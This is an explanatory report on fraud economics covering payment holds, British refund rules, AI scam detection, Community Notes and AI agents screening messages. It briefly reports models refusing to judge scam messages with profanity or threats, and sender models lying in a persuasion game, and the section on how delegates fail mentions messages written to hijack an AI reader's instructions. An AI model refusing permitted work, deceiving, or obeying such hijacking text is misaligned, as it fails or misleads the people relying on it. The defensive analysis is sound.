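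Many firms also require a second person to approve large payments. This works well if the second person looks for separate evidence. Suppose one fraud in ten fools the first approver. If the second is equally careful and checks independently, one fraud in 100 gets through. If the second mostly relies on the first and accepts 80% of the frauds that the first accepted, eight in 100 get through. The Arup thieves were already imitating several people on one call, and they could have invited a second approver to it.

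With a *payee name check*, the bank compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. The scaffolding thief wants the clerk to believe the payment is going to the supplier, so the clerk would type the supplier's name, and an account in a money mule's name would produce a warning. The check would have been less useful at Arup, because the transaction was supposed to be secret and the employee may not have known who should receive the money. The thieves could therefore have supplied the real names on their accounts.

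At the building firm's accounts office, nine of the 60 weekly requests to change bank details are fraudulent. Suppose a name check flags 80% of those and 5% of the genuine ones. If the clerk called only about flagged requests, the office would make about $9,400 a week, compared with $19,100 from calling about all 60. The name check is more useful in addition to calling about every request. If the clerk misses one fraud in 100 when calling, an average of $495 a week still goes to fraudsters, and the name check would reduce that to $99.

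A *hold* delays a payment that somebody finds suspicious, while a *cooling-off period* delays payments automatically, for example those to every new payee. Either could have saved much of Arup's money even if nobody had looked into the transfers. Suppose the employee made three equal transfers a day from Monday to Friday and contacted head office the following Monday. If each transfer had waited until the end of the fourth business day after the order, only the first Monday's three would have left by then. The other 12, worth HK$160 million, would still have been in Arup's account.

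A limit on new payees could have saved more. If each new payee could receive no more than $10,000 in its first week, five accounts could have received at most $50,000 in total. The limit would also hold up genuine large payments, so the firm would need to allow exceptions. A thief will ask for one, so each exception should require a call-back.

### When a hold is worth the delay

Holding a payment is worthwhile when

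fraud risk × amount × chance that the delay exposes the fraud > cost of the delay

Suppose a bank flags a £3,000 payment that has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, and a delay would expose 40% of such frauds. Delaying the payment would then save £24 on average. If the delay takes half an hour of a bank employee's time, at £15, and four days' interest at 5%, it costs £16.64. If one delayed payment in 100 also causes £500 of trouble, such as a lost purchase, that adds £5 on average. The total cost is then £21.64, so the delay is only just worthwhile, and it wouldn't be for a £1,000 payment.

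Holding every payment would make much less sense. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, calculated that about one in 10,000 bank transfers over the Faster Payments system in 2021 was a scam. With the other numbers unchanged, a hold on an ordinary payment would be worth about 12 pence.

Small scams are also a poor target for delays. Payments of under £300 for goods that didn't exist or weren't as described made up almost half of the cases at seven large firms. At 2% and 40%, holding one of these payments is worth at most £2.40. Investment scams were 6% of cases but 22% of the money lost.

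#### How long to wait

The 40% is the hardest number to estimate, and most of the benefit of a delay may come early. At one firm that would hold payments as long as necessary, staff settled 92% of confirmed scam alerts on the same day, another 2% the next day, and about 5% later. Another firm cancelled the payments in 38% of its alerts because it couldn't resolve them by the end of the next business day. Customers resubmitted the payments in 8% of alerts, and the firm never learned what happened in the other 30%. Some of those customers may have paid the scammer through another bank.

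These figures give a rough value for the extra days. Of 1,000 flagged payments, 20 would be fraudulent and a long hold would expose eight. If 5% of those discoveries came after the next business day, the extra time would save 0.4 of a payment, or £1,200 at £3,000 a payment. That is about £3 for each of the 380 unresolved payments, which wouldn't cover much staff time. But the slow cases are often investment and romance scams, which involve larger sums. At £50,000 a payment, the extra days would be worth about £53 for each unresolved payment.

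Delaying a payment helps only if somebody uses the time to change the victim's mind. UK Finance describes an 82-year-old woman who wanted to send £475,000 to a friend for a house. Her bank refused, warned the investment bank that held her savings, and involved the police. She kept proposing new ways to send the money until police and relatives persuaded her it was a scam. Another customer, aged 76, lost £262,000 to a bitcoin scheme. She went to her branch to have each block on her payments removed, and kept paying after police had met her there. The bank didn't believe it could legally hold the money any longer.

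#### The British rule on holds

Since October 2024, British banks have had more time to investigate payments they suspect are fraudulent. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally require a payment to arrive by the end of the next business day, but the amended rules let the payer's bank wait until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. By the same deadline, it must generally tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it needs. The bank can use the extra time only to make enquiries about the payment.

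Under the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), an unusual payment isn't automatically suspicious. A bank that delays a payment must cover interest and charges that result directly, such as a late fee on a credit card, but it doesn't have to compensate the customer for a missed investment opportunity. The bank therefore bears only part of the cost of a false alarm.

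The Treasury valued the rule at £87.7 million after discounting future benefits, nearly all of it from refunds that banks would no longer have to pay. The government's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) accepted this estimate in its review, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), after rejecting a first version that put the yearly benefit to business at £33.1 million. The Treasury cut that yearly figure to £9.3 million, mostly by correcting a spreadsheet error in the number of payments that trigger alerts, which it finally put at 0.04% to 0.24% of all payments. The £87.7 million estimate still leaves out most of the cost of running the holds, and the RPC rated the plan for monitoring the results as weak.

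### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. Victims filed 22,364 complaints that referred to AI and reported losses of about $893 million, according to PPC Land. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses (iTnews, *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). Business email compromise, which includes emails like the scaffolding one, cost $3 billion in total, according to the centre's brochure (IC3).

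The FBI says the AI figures may be too low. A clerk who pays a thief usually doesn't know whether software wrote the email, and so has no reason to mention AI in a complaint. The figures could also be too high in some cases, since a victim might mention AI because the scammer was selling a fake AI investment. A few large frauds can change the total, and one the size of Arup's would add almost 3%. One year of data can't show how fast AI-assisted fraud is growing.

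### Who can prevent a loss most cheaply

When a fraud succeeds, the law can leave the loss with the victim or move it to somebody else, such as a bank. A common principle in the economics of law, developed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to place the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

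Suppose fraud costs an average of $50 per request to change bank details, and a firm's clerk can prevent it with a $3.33 call. If the bank could prevent it only with a $20 investigation, the firm should bear the loss. If the bank had to refund the firm, the firm might stop calling, and the bank would then spend six times as much to prevent the same fraud.

The answer may be different for a private customer. Someone who thinks they are talking to their bank sees only one convincing request. The bank that receives the money may see a new account receive transfers from a dozen strangers and be emptied within minutes, and it can watch for that pattern across millions of accounts.

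Often several parties could each prevent part of a loss, and splitting the loss between them weakens each one's incentive to do so. If two banks each pay half of a £100 loss, neither gains by spending £60 to prevent it, although together they would be £40 better off if one of them did.

### The British refund rules

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks somebody into making a transfer. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay, can deduct up to £100, and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. The receiving bank covers half of the refund. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* says the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected.

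A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was particularly careless, for example by ignoring a relevant warning. It can't use that exception or the £100 deduction against a vulnerable customer if the vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities. They exclude payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. A building firm that handles 1,000 supplier messages a week would be too large to qualify, so the clerk's call is still its main protection.

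Many banks were already refunding customers under a voluntary code, which covered about 90% of relevant transactions by 2022. Members refunded 68% of losses in 2023, while most other firms refunded 17%. The new rules therefore made the most difference to firms outside the code and to every bank that received stolen money.

#### What happened to fraud

Frontier Economics compared the first year of the rules with April to December 2023, before firms knew the final details. These are the main changes, with yearly totals for 2023 and 2025 in the last two rows:

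| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses on scam payments abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| Losses on scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

Allowing for the usual summer peak, losses within Britain were about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. The firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their size reduced it the most. The rate fell by 52% to 94% at the five worst firms and by at most 23% at the five best. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period often do better in the next by chance. But firms also said that the cost of refunds had made them act. One firm outside the old code called the rules "the main driver behind the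 investment" in its new controls.

The rules applied to everyone at once, so nobody can compare these firms with similar ones that didn't have to follow them. The estimate also includes only scams that victims reported within six months. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so the evaluation can't yet show whether the rules reduced them.

Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Their total refund bill didn't change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

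#### Whether the fraud moved elsewhere

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Scam losses on payments abroad were fairly steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose by £39 million. If the rules caused the whole increase, it would more than cancel the net benefit. Frontier Economics also estimates that the rules prevented another £18 million of scams that victims haven't reported yet. With both adjustments, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year.

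Frontier Economics still thinks the rules were worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without them. That is plausible, but the size of the benefit depends on how much growth they prevented, which nobody has measured. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges were already rising before the rules, so displacement is a weaker explanation for that rise.

#### Three official refund rates

British sources give refund rates of 65%, 88% and 97% under the same rules. The 65% is a share of nearly all confirmed losses, including many that the rules exclude. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) counts only qualifying claims, and found that firms refunded 88% of the losses on them, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. Customers made 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified, so the average refund was about £1,050 per qualifying claim.

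The PSR also reports that firms refund 97% of claims covered by the rules. The 88% is probably lower because its total includes losses above the £85,000 limit and amounts that banks deducted. The 65% is the better starting point for estimating how likely a scam victim is to get their money back, because victims don't choose whether the scammer asks for a type of payment that the rules cover. That figure is an average, and individual firms range from 21% to 94%, although some of the gap comes from how they record claims.

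### Whether refunds make people careless

People with insurance have less reason to avoid a loss. Suppose a £3,000 payment has a 1% chance of being a scam, and the customer values their time at £15 an hour. Without a refund, the customer loses £30 on average, which justifies two hours of checking. With a refund of all but £100, the average loss is £1, which justifies four minutes. That is enough time to ring a bank or ask a relative, but not to research an investment.

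So far there is little sign that customers have become more careless. The PSR reports that firms rejected about 3% of claims over the 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026, because the customer hadn't taken enough care. Losses also fell, so if people did take less care, the banks' new controls more than offset it.

Rejections are a poor measure of how careful customers are, though. Firms told Frontier Economics they found the standard hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on these grounds while others rejected none, and customers are unlikely to differ that much between firms. A few firms also suspected that more customers were inventing scams to collect refunds. Confirmed cases of this made up 0.5% of claims by value.

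In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rules. People can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, so the first year is weak evidence of how they will behave once most of them know about it. Customers also have reasons to be careful even if they expect a refund. Frontier Economics cites survey evidence in which 85% of victims reported long-term effects.

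A better test would compare customers who expect to lose £100 with customers who expect to lose nothing. Firms outside the old voluntary code made the deduction in 93% of cases and members did so in 53%, so there is some variation to study. A bank could also tell a randomly chosen group about the refund rules and see whether they ignore more warnings than other customers.

The objection is stronger for companies. The accounts office can prevent most of its losses with a cheap call, and has staff whose job includes making it. If refunds were guaranteed, a manager might stop the calls to save the $200 a week they cost. So it seems sensible to leave larger firms out of the refund rules, even if some of them lose a lot of money.

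### Making telephone companies and platforms share the cost

Banks complain that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. According to figures cited by Frontier Economics, 69% of British cases started on online platforms and 12% with calls or texts. Calls and texts led to larger losses per case, so each source accounted for about 30% of the money lost. The refund rules don't make platforms or telecoms companies liable. The PSR planned to consult from December 2026 on collecting yearly data about the platforms scammers use most, and to announce decisions in May 2027. Publishing this data might embarrass platforms, but it wouldn't require them to pay for the losses.

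Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes telephone companies pay in some cases. It covers phishing in which someone enters their login details on a fake site and a thief then uses them to take money. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company didn't, for example by failing to filter texts for malicious links, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

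The banks' duties include two kinds of delay. After a customer activates a new digital security token for approving transactions, the bank must block high-risk activity for 12 hours. It must also stop or hold payments that would rapidly drain an account containing S$50,000 or more.

The framework doesn't cover payments that victims make themselves, so it wouldn't help with the scaffolding email. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 does cover such payments when individuals make them. Police can order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. An order might have saved the British customer who lost £262,000, since her bank and the police had both tried to stop her. But it also takes control of an adult's money while that person still insists the payment is genuine, so the police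 are supposed to use it only as a last resort.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 goes further in sharing responsibility. It lets the government impose duties on whole industries, and the government chose to start with banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms. Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and the largest penalties exceed A$50 million. The act also protects companies for up to 28 days while they investigate a suspected scam and act in good faith to disrupt it.

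Australian victims don't get an automatic refund, but they can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, and more than one company may have to contribute. This gives customers more reason to be careful than the British rules do, and it also covers the platforms where many scams start. But someone who saw a fake advertisement, took a scammer's call and then paid by bank transfer may have to wait while three companies argue about which of them failed. British firms, by comparison, close 82% of claims within five business days.

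## Handing the checking to software or a third party

A bank that has to refund its customers has a reason to look for fraud on their behalf. Recipients can also hand over checking to software, a company or an institution. This *delegated checking* can close much of the cost gap, because having a program read a message costs about as much as having one write it. One investigation can also protect many recipients.

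Suppose the building firm's accounts office has a program read 200 messages for one cent each, and the program passes four of them (2%) to the clerk, who calls about each one. The software costs $2 and the calls cost $13.33, for a total of about $15. Calling about all 200 would cost $667.

That comparison leaves out the frauds the software misses. At the office's usual rate, two of the 200 messages are harmful, and each costs the firm $5,000 on average if nobody catches it.

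| How the office handles 200 messages | Cost of checking | Average loss to fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk calls about all of them | $667 | $0 | $667 |
| Software that misses 1% of harmful messages | $15 | $100 | $115 |
| Software that misses 3% | $15 | $300 | $315 |
| Software that misses 10% | $15 | $1,000 | $1,015 |
| No software, clerk calls about the 12 bank changes | $40 | $100 | $140 |

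The software is better than calling about everything if it misses fewer than about 6.5% of harmful messages, and better than calling about every change of bank details if it misses fewer than about 1.2%. Cheaper models would hardly change these limits, because most of the $15 pays for the clerk.

Delegation has a clearer advantage when each message can do only a little harm. If a harmful message cost $50, the clerk would spend $667 to prevent $100 of losses, so an office without software should trust every message. Software that missed 3% of harmful messages would reduce the office's total cost from $100 to about $18.

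Sharing an investigation lowers the cost further. If a phisher uses the same web domain in 100 emails, one $3.33 investigation of that domain could protect all 100 recipients for about three cents each, the same as the cost of sending each email. But the investigation helps only recipients who haven't acted on the email yet.

### Scam detection on phones

Google's Pixel phones have Call Screen, software that answers a call and asks who is calling and why. Samsung's Galaxy phones get a similar feature with the One UI 8.5 update, according to Sholtz (2026) in *These Android Phones Have Built-In Spam Call Protection That Actually Works*.

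Another feature, Scam Detection, monitors calls for speech patterns common in fraud. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes an IT professional who took a call that seemed to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address. A warning on the phone made him pause, so he hung up and checked his banking app, which showed no fraudulent charge. Google chose this single example, and the announcement gives no error rates. Google also reports more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that total includes every alert about potential spam.

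In October 2026 Google announced a stronger kind of check for calls that claim to come from a bank. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, explains that the phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank made the call, and if it didn't, hangs up and alerts the user. Like the clerk's call to the supplier, this works however convincing the caller is, but it covers only participating banks. A separate opt-in setting sends conversations with unknown senders to a language model in the cloud, which looks for signs of a scam.

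Independent tests of language models on scam texts are less encouraging. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) reports how four models classified 175,430 scam messages that people had posted on Reddit. The researchers asked each model whether a text looked like a scam, as an ordinary user might. LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless messages. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams, and a model trained to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of the harmless messages.

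At LLaMA 3.3's error rates, the accounts office's 200 messages would cost about $700, slightly more than if the clerk called about every one. Newer models may do better. But the harmless messages came from a collection of casual chats, which are probably easier to tell from scams than a real supplier's emails.

Some models also refuse to judge certain messages. GPT-5 refused 3.5% of the scam texts because of their content, such as profanity. In the 100-call test reported in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), models refused recordings that contained swearing, threats or callers posing as police. Software that treats a refusal as "not a scam" would let through some of the most aggressive callers, so it should pass anything a model refuses to judge to a person.

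Two other laboratory results are promising but limited. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two commercial models were 97% and 87% accurate at recognising scam scenarios. The paper warns that such systems may invent legal facts when they advise people how to respond. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) shows that software can make useful predictions before a call ends. However, the main test used scripted conversations with synthetic voices, and the software ran on a server, not a phone. It also didn't measure how soon after the fraud began a warning would come.

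### Fact-checkers and crowd-written notes

One correction to a false claim in a public post can serve everyone who sees the post, but professional fact-checkers are often too slow to help most of them. During the 2022 American midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared, according to research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

The social network X lets volunteers write corrections, called Community Notes, and rate each other's notes. A note appears under the post for everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Published notes are generally good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. It also cites estimates that a note reduces a post's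 spread by 46% to 62%. A four-year review, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), reports that notes reduce reposts by nearly 50% but that delays limit their overall effect.

Laprevotte reports that only 9% of notes ever appear, on average 26 hours after the post. At Meta, which adopted a similar system, 6% appear. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes rated "helpful" took a median of 6.2 hours, and an average of 21.7, to reach that status after being written. For health claims, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 for a verdict, while 87.9% of notes never received a verdict.

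Historically, about 80% of the activity on a post had already happened when its note appeared, so a note that halves the remaining activity removes only about 10% of the total.

The shortage is mostly of people to rate the notes. X's scoring method in effect starts each note with about nine ratings of zero, so a few enthusiastic raters can't publish it on their own. If a note has k ratings, it passes when

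average rating ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

after adjustments for each rater's generosity and point of view. With ten ratings the average has to be at least 0.76, but with 100 it needs to be only 0.44. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met every other condition for publication, and found that 34% already had high enough ratings and only needed more of them. Many won't get more. Among those old enough to judge, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

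Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence from its ratings is at least as strong as it was for several notes X has already published. On past data, this would have published almost 36,000 more notes, but the notes published under both this rule and X's own would have appeared only 0.9 hours sooner at the median. Loosening the rules is also risky, because in simulations a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters can already suppress helpful notes.

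AI now writes many of the notes, although human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe a program that wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those X displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. It therefore produced almost four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined. It does this partly by choosing posts that are likely to earn a note, and by deleting notes that get poor early ratings. Since X first admitted AI writers in September 2025, the number of new notes displayed each day has risen by 86%.

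Many people ask X's chatbot, Grok, instead of waiting for a note. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that in 85.7% of the posts that eventually received a helpful note, users had called on Grok before the note appeared. Requests to verify a claim came about 15 hours before the first helpful note. Grok is faster, but unlike a note, its answer doesn't have to win over people who disagree with each other before it is shown.

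None of this would help with the scaffolding email, because only the clerk sees it. Campaigns that send each voter a different private message can avoid public correction in the same way.

### Whose side an assistant is on

Unlike a filter, an assistant that manages somebody's mail may be able to look up a supplier, reply or make a payment. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, examine how such AI agents might change markets. They argue that people will use agents to make better decisions, or to make similar or even slightly worse ones with much less effort. An agent could compare quotes from a hundred scaffolding firms, and flattering advertisements would probably influence it less than they would a person. But Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to start designing information to influence agents instead.

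They also warn that agents could worsen congestion by making messages almost free to send. Suppose the accounts office's 200 messages become 20,000. The software's bill rises to a manageable $200. But if the software still passes on 2% of messages, the clerk has to make 400 calls, which take 33 hours and cost $1,333, twice what it used to cost to check everything by hand. Delegation can keep up with a growing number of messages only if the share that needs a person falls.

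Who supplies the agent matters too. Shahidi and colleagues compare a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for its user across many sites, with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its customers. The platform's agent is easy to use and can draw on the platform's data, but it may steer users towards whatever earns the platform most. The user's own agent is more likely to follow the user's wishes, but it costs more to maintain and platforms may block it.

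Rothschild argues in a published comment, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, that agents supplied by a business clearly serve that business. He expects consumers to move to assistants they control, which would deal directly with businesses' agents. Platforms could prevent this by restricting which agents can talk to each other. Such closed systems also have advantages for a defender. *The Agentic Economy* (2025), which Rothschild co-wrote, says they could screen out fraudulent agents and offer insurance against an agent's mistakes.

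A free assistant may take up time worth more than the price of a subscription. Suppose it lets through five paid promotions a day, and each takes the user ten seconds to dismiss. That uses up about five hours a year, worth $203 at $40 an hour. A subscription without promotions would be cheaper at $10 a month, or $120 a year.

### How well AI decides what to check

An assistant that can look things up still has to choose which claims are worth checking. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests this choice with a game between two language models. The sender receives 12 or 24 facts about a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim. It then writes a message that can state, exaggerate or omit any of these facts, or include invented ones.

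The receiver can in principle check up to half the facts, but its budget allows only two to four checks in the smaller game and three to eight in the larger one. It then estimates all the facts, including any the sender left out. Its score is its accuracy minus a deduction for the checks it made. The sender scores points when the receiver overrates certain facts. It loses points for each claim it makes and incurs a penalty if a check exposes a lie.

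Five models played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing. These are the average results for the smaller game:

| Model | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks | Score as receiver | Score as sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
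| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.47 |

All five receivers were about equally accurate. They differed mainly in how much they spent, and GPT-4.1 mini spent more on checks than its accuracy was worth.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models good at persuading tend to be poor at resisting persuasion. This pattern holds for four of the models, but GPT-4.1 mini was weak in both roles, and including it leaves almost no relationship between the two rankings. Receivers' scores also depended heavily on spending, so the better persuaders weren't necessarily easier to fool.

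Grok scored higher with a limit on its spending. The researchers told it how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, and asked it to spend no more than 1.25 times their average. Its score rose by 6.5% in the larger game, where it spent 19% less on checks, and by less than 1% in the smaller game.

The researchers also changed what the receiver could check. When it couldn't check anything, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the game automatically verified every fact the sender stated, the sender largely stopped inventing things and left out the unfavourable facts instead. The receiver was most accurate with automatic verification and least accurate with no checks at all.

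### Whether one inconsistency exposes a lie

Some people argue that checking will always have an advantage over lying. A lie has to be consistent with every bank record, photograph and delivery note that bears on it, while a checker needs to find only one contradiction. On this view, lies will become harder to sustain as software reduces the work of comparing records.

Suppose a false story has a probability d of contradicting each of n independent records. A checker who compares it with all of them finds at least one contradiction with probability

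1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If each record has a 10% chance of contradicting a false story, a checker that compares each story with 20 records and rejects it after one contradiction would catch 88% of false stories. But honest people make mistakes, and records contain errors. If each record has a 2% chance of contradicting a true story, the same checker would reject 33% of true stories. Requiring two contradictions would reduce that to 6%, but the checker would then catch only 61% of false stories.

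A method that checks a message's claims can't work if the message makes no checkable claims. In a "wrong number" scam, a stranger sends a friendly text that seems meant for somebody else, then tries to turn the reply into a conversation. The four models in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* did worst on these messages and also struggled with romance scams. The scammer eventually has to make a claim or ask for money, which gives a checker something to examine, but by then the victim may trust the scammer more than the checker.

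By contrast, software could confirm nearly every fact in the scaffolding email, but not who owns the bank account, and each match would make the email look more genuine. The thief also needs the lie to last only until Friday, so a contradiction in next month's accounts would come too late.

The argument is more convincing for a lie that has to last. A company that invents sales for years has to keep its invoices, tax returns and bank statements consistent, and an auditor has time to compare them. Even then, the company may be able to mislead people by choosing which true facts to disclose, as the senders in the game did when the receiver could verify everything they said.

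### How delegates fail

A delegate has to read the sender's message, so the sender can try to influence the delegate. *Verification Required* excluded messages written to hijack the receiver's instructions, so real senders have more options than those in the game. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to exploit agents' decision rules much as some websites manipulate search rankings. A firm can't rule this out, but it can limit the damage by giving the program that reads strangers' messages no power to change records or send money.

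Like a second approver for payments, a second program adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two programs each miss 3% of harmful messages independently, the average loss on the office's 200 messages is $9. If the second misses 60% of the harmful messages the first missed, the average loss is $180. Products from different companies may use the same underlying model, and even different models can make mistakes on the same messages, as they did with wrong-number texts. When millions of people rely on one model, a thief who finds a way past it can use it against all of them.

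People may also stop paying attention once software is checking for them. In Winokur and colleagues' experiment, people missed about 25% of phishing emails. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of scams. If the same people used software with that miss rate, stayed equally alert, and made mistakes independent of the software's, fewer than 5% of scams would get past both. If they left everything to the software, 18.8% would get through, and most of the improvement over checking alone would be lost. These rates come from different kinds of message, so the result is only a rough guide.

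Rothschild argues that researchers should compare agents with the people they would replace, not with a perfect judge. By that standard, the software still does better than unaided readers here. But a firm deciding whether to keep its human checks should compare software alone with software and people together.

### Choosing, testing and limiting a delegate

A recipient choosing a delegate should ask who pays for it and what evidence it can use besides the message. A program that can compare an account number with the supplier file is more likely to catch the scaffolding thief than one that only judges the wording.

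The firm can then test the program with harmful messages of its own. If the program catches all of 45 test messages, the firm can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6.5%, the rate below which it beats calling about everything. To show that it beats calling only about bank changes, the program would have to catch all of about 250 messages. The tests should resemble the firm's own mail, because a program that recognises fake parcel notices may still miss supplier fraud. The firm should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

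Someone should also read a random sample of the messages the program rejects, since the firm may not otherwise notice false alarms.

Rothschild distinguishes an agent that helps with a task from one that completes a transaction, because mistakes in a transaction can cost much more. The accounts office could let software sort its mail, look up suppliers and prepare calls, but still have the clerk call about every change of bank details. The office should also decide in advance how much the software may spend on checks and which cases it must pass to a person.

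The contract should say who pays when the delegate misses a fraud. The law hasn't settled whether responsibility should fall on the person who delegated the decision, someone who acted on the output, or the company that built the software. Shahidi and colleagues describe the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software and its updates, as the most advanced attempt so far to deal with these questions.

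### Who is left without one

The people who most need a delegate may not have one. Google offers Scam Detection for calls on Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States, but users have to turn it on. *Google's Scam Detection Doesn't Support Your Android Phone?* (Ariedo, 2026) suggests five other apps for people with incompatible phones, who then have to decide whether to trust another company. Language can be a barrier too, because a model that works well in English may raise far more false alarms in Hindi or Bangla.

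Delegates also do little to protect people who don't have one. An unfiltered tailored email earns its sender about 32 cents on average. If half of all recipients had software that stopped 97% of these emails, the average would fall to about 16 cents, still more than five times the cost of sending one, so senders who couldn't tell who had the software would keep emailing everyone.

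## Handling applications, bug reports and public comments that all look well prepared

A payments desk can turn most strangers away and lose little. But an employer with a vacancy, a software project that asks the public to report security flaws, or an agency drafting a rule has to read much of what strangers send, because some of them know things it needs. The effort of writing used to help readers sort these messages, because someone who spent an evening on a letter about one particular job probably wanted that job and understood what it involved. Software can now produce the same letter for a few cents. Most of these senders are honest, so the main problem is the volume of messages, and proving who wrote each one does little to reduce it.

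### When effort is a sign of merit

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an applicant's effort can inform an employer. Suppose employers assume that anyone who sends a well-tailored letter is good at the job. The letters then separate good applicants from bad ones only if

cost to a good applicant < gain from seeming good < cost to a bad applicant

Suppose a place on the shortlist is worth $50 to any applicant, and applicants value their time at $20 an hour. A good applicant, who knows the work, can write a convincing letter in an hour, while a bad one needs three. The letter costs the good applicant $20 and the bad one $60, so only the good one writes it. If software can write either letter for three cents, both applicants send one, and the employer can no longer use the letters to tell them apart.

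A flat application fee can keep out bad applicants without also keeping out good ones only if the bad ones expect to gain less, for example because an interview usually exposes them. If a place on the shortlist were worth $50 to a good applicant and $10 to a bad one, a $20 fee would keep out only the bad one. If it were worth $50 to both, both would pay a $30 fee and neither would pay $60.

### What happened to cover letters

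Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal. They studied coding jobs with bids of $30 to $250. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job advertisement, and click records to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it.

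Before language models became common, a one-standard-deviation increase in how well a proposal was tailored improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort, and freelancers who made more effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. After language models spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

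Galdin and Silbert then used the older data to build a model of the market, and simulated what would happen if freelancers could send only a price:

| Outcome | Change without informative proposals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' total gain | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Up by less than 1% |
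| Total gain for both sides | −1% |

In the simulation, employers hardly lose, because lower wages make up for weaker freelancers. Able freelancers lose more, partly because they tend to charge more and employers now choose mainly on price. The simulation assumes that proposals become completely uninformative and that employers don't start interviewing or testing people instead. It is therefore better evidence of how much employers had relied on proposals than of what later happened to hiring.

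Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of a freelancing site's writing tool in April 2023. Only members on the more expensive plans could use it, so the study could compare freelancers with and without access. The data cover 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs over eight months. The study measured tailoring by how many words a cover letter shared with the job advertisement, giving more weight to unusual words.

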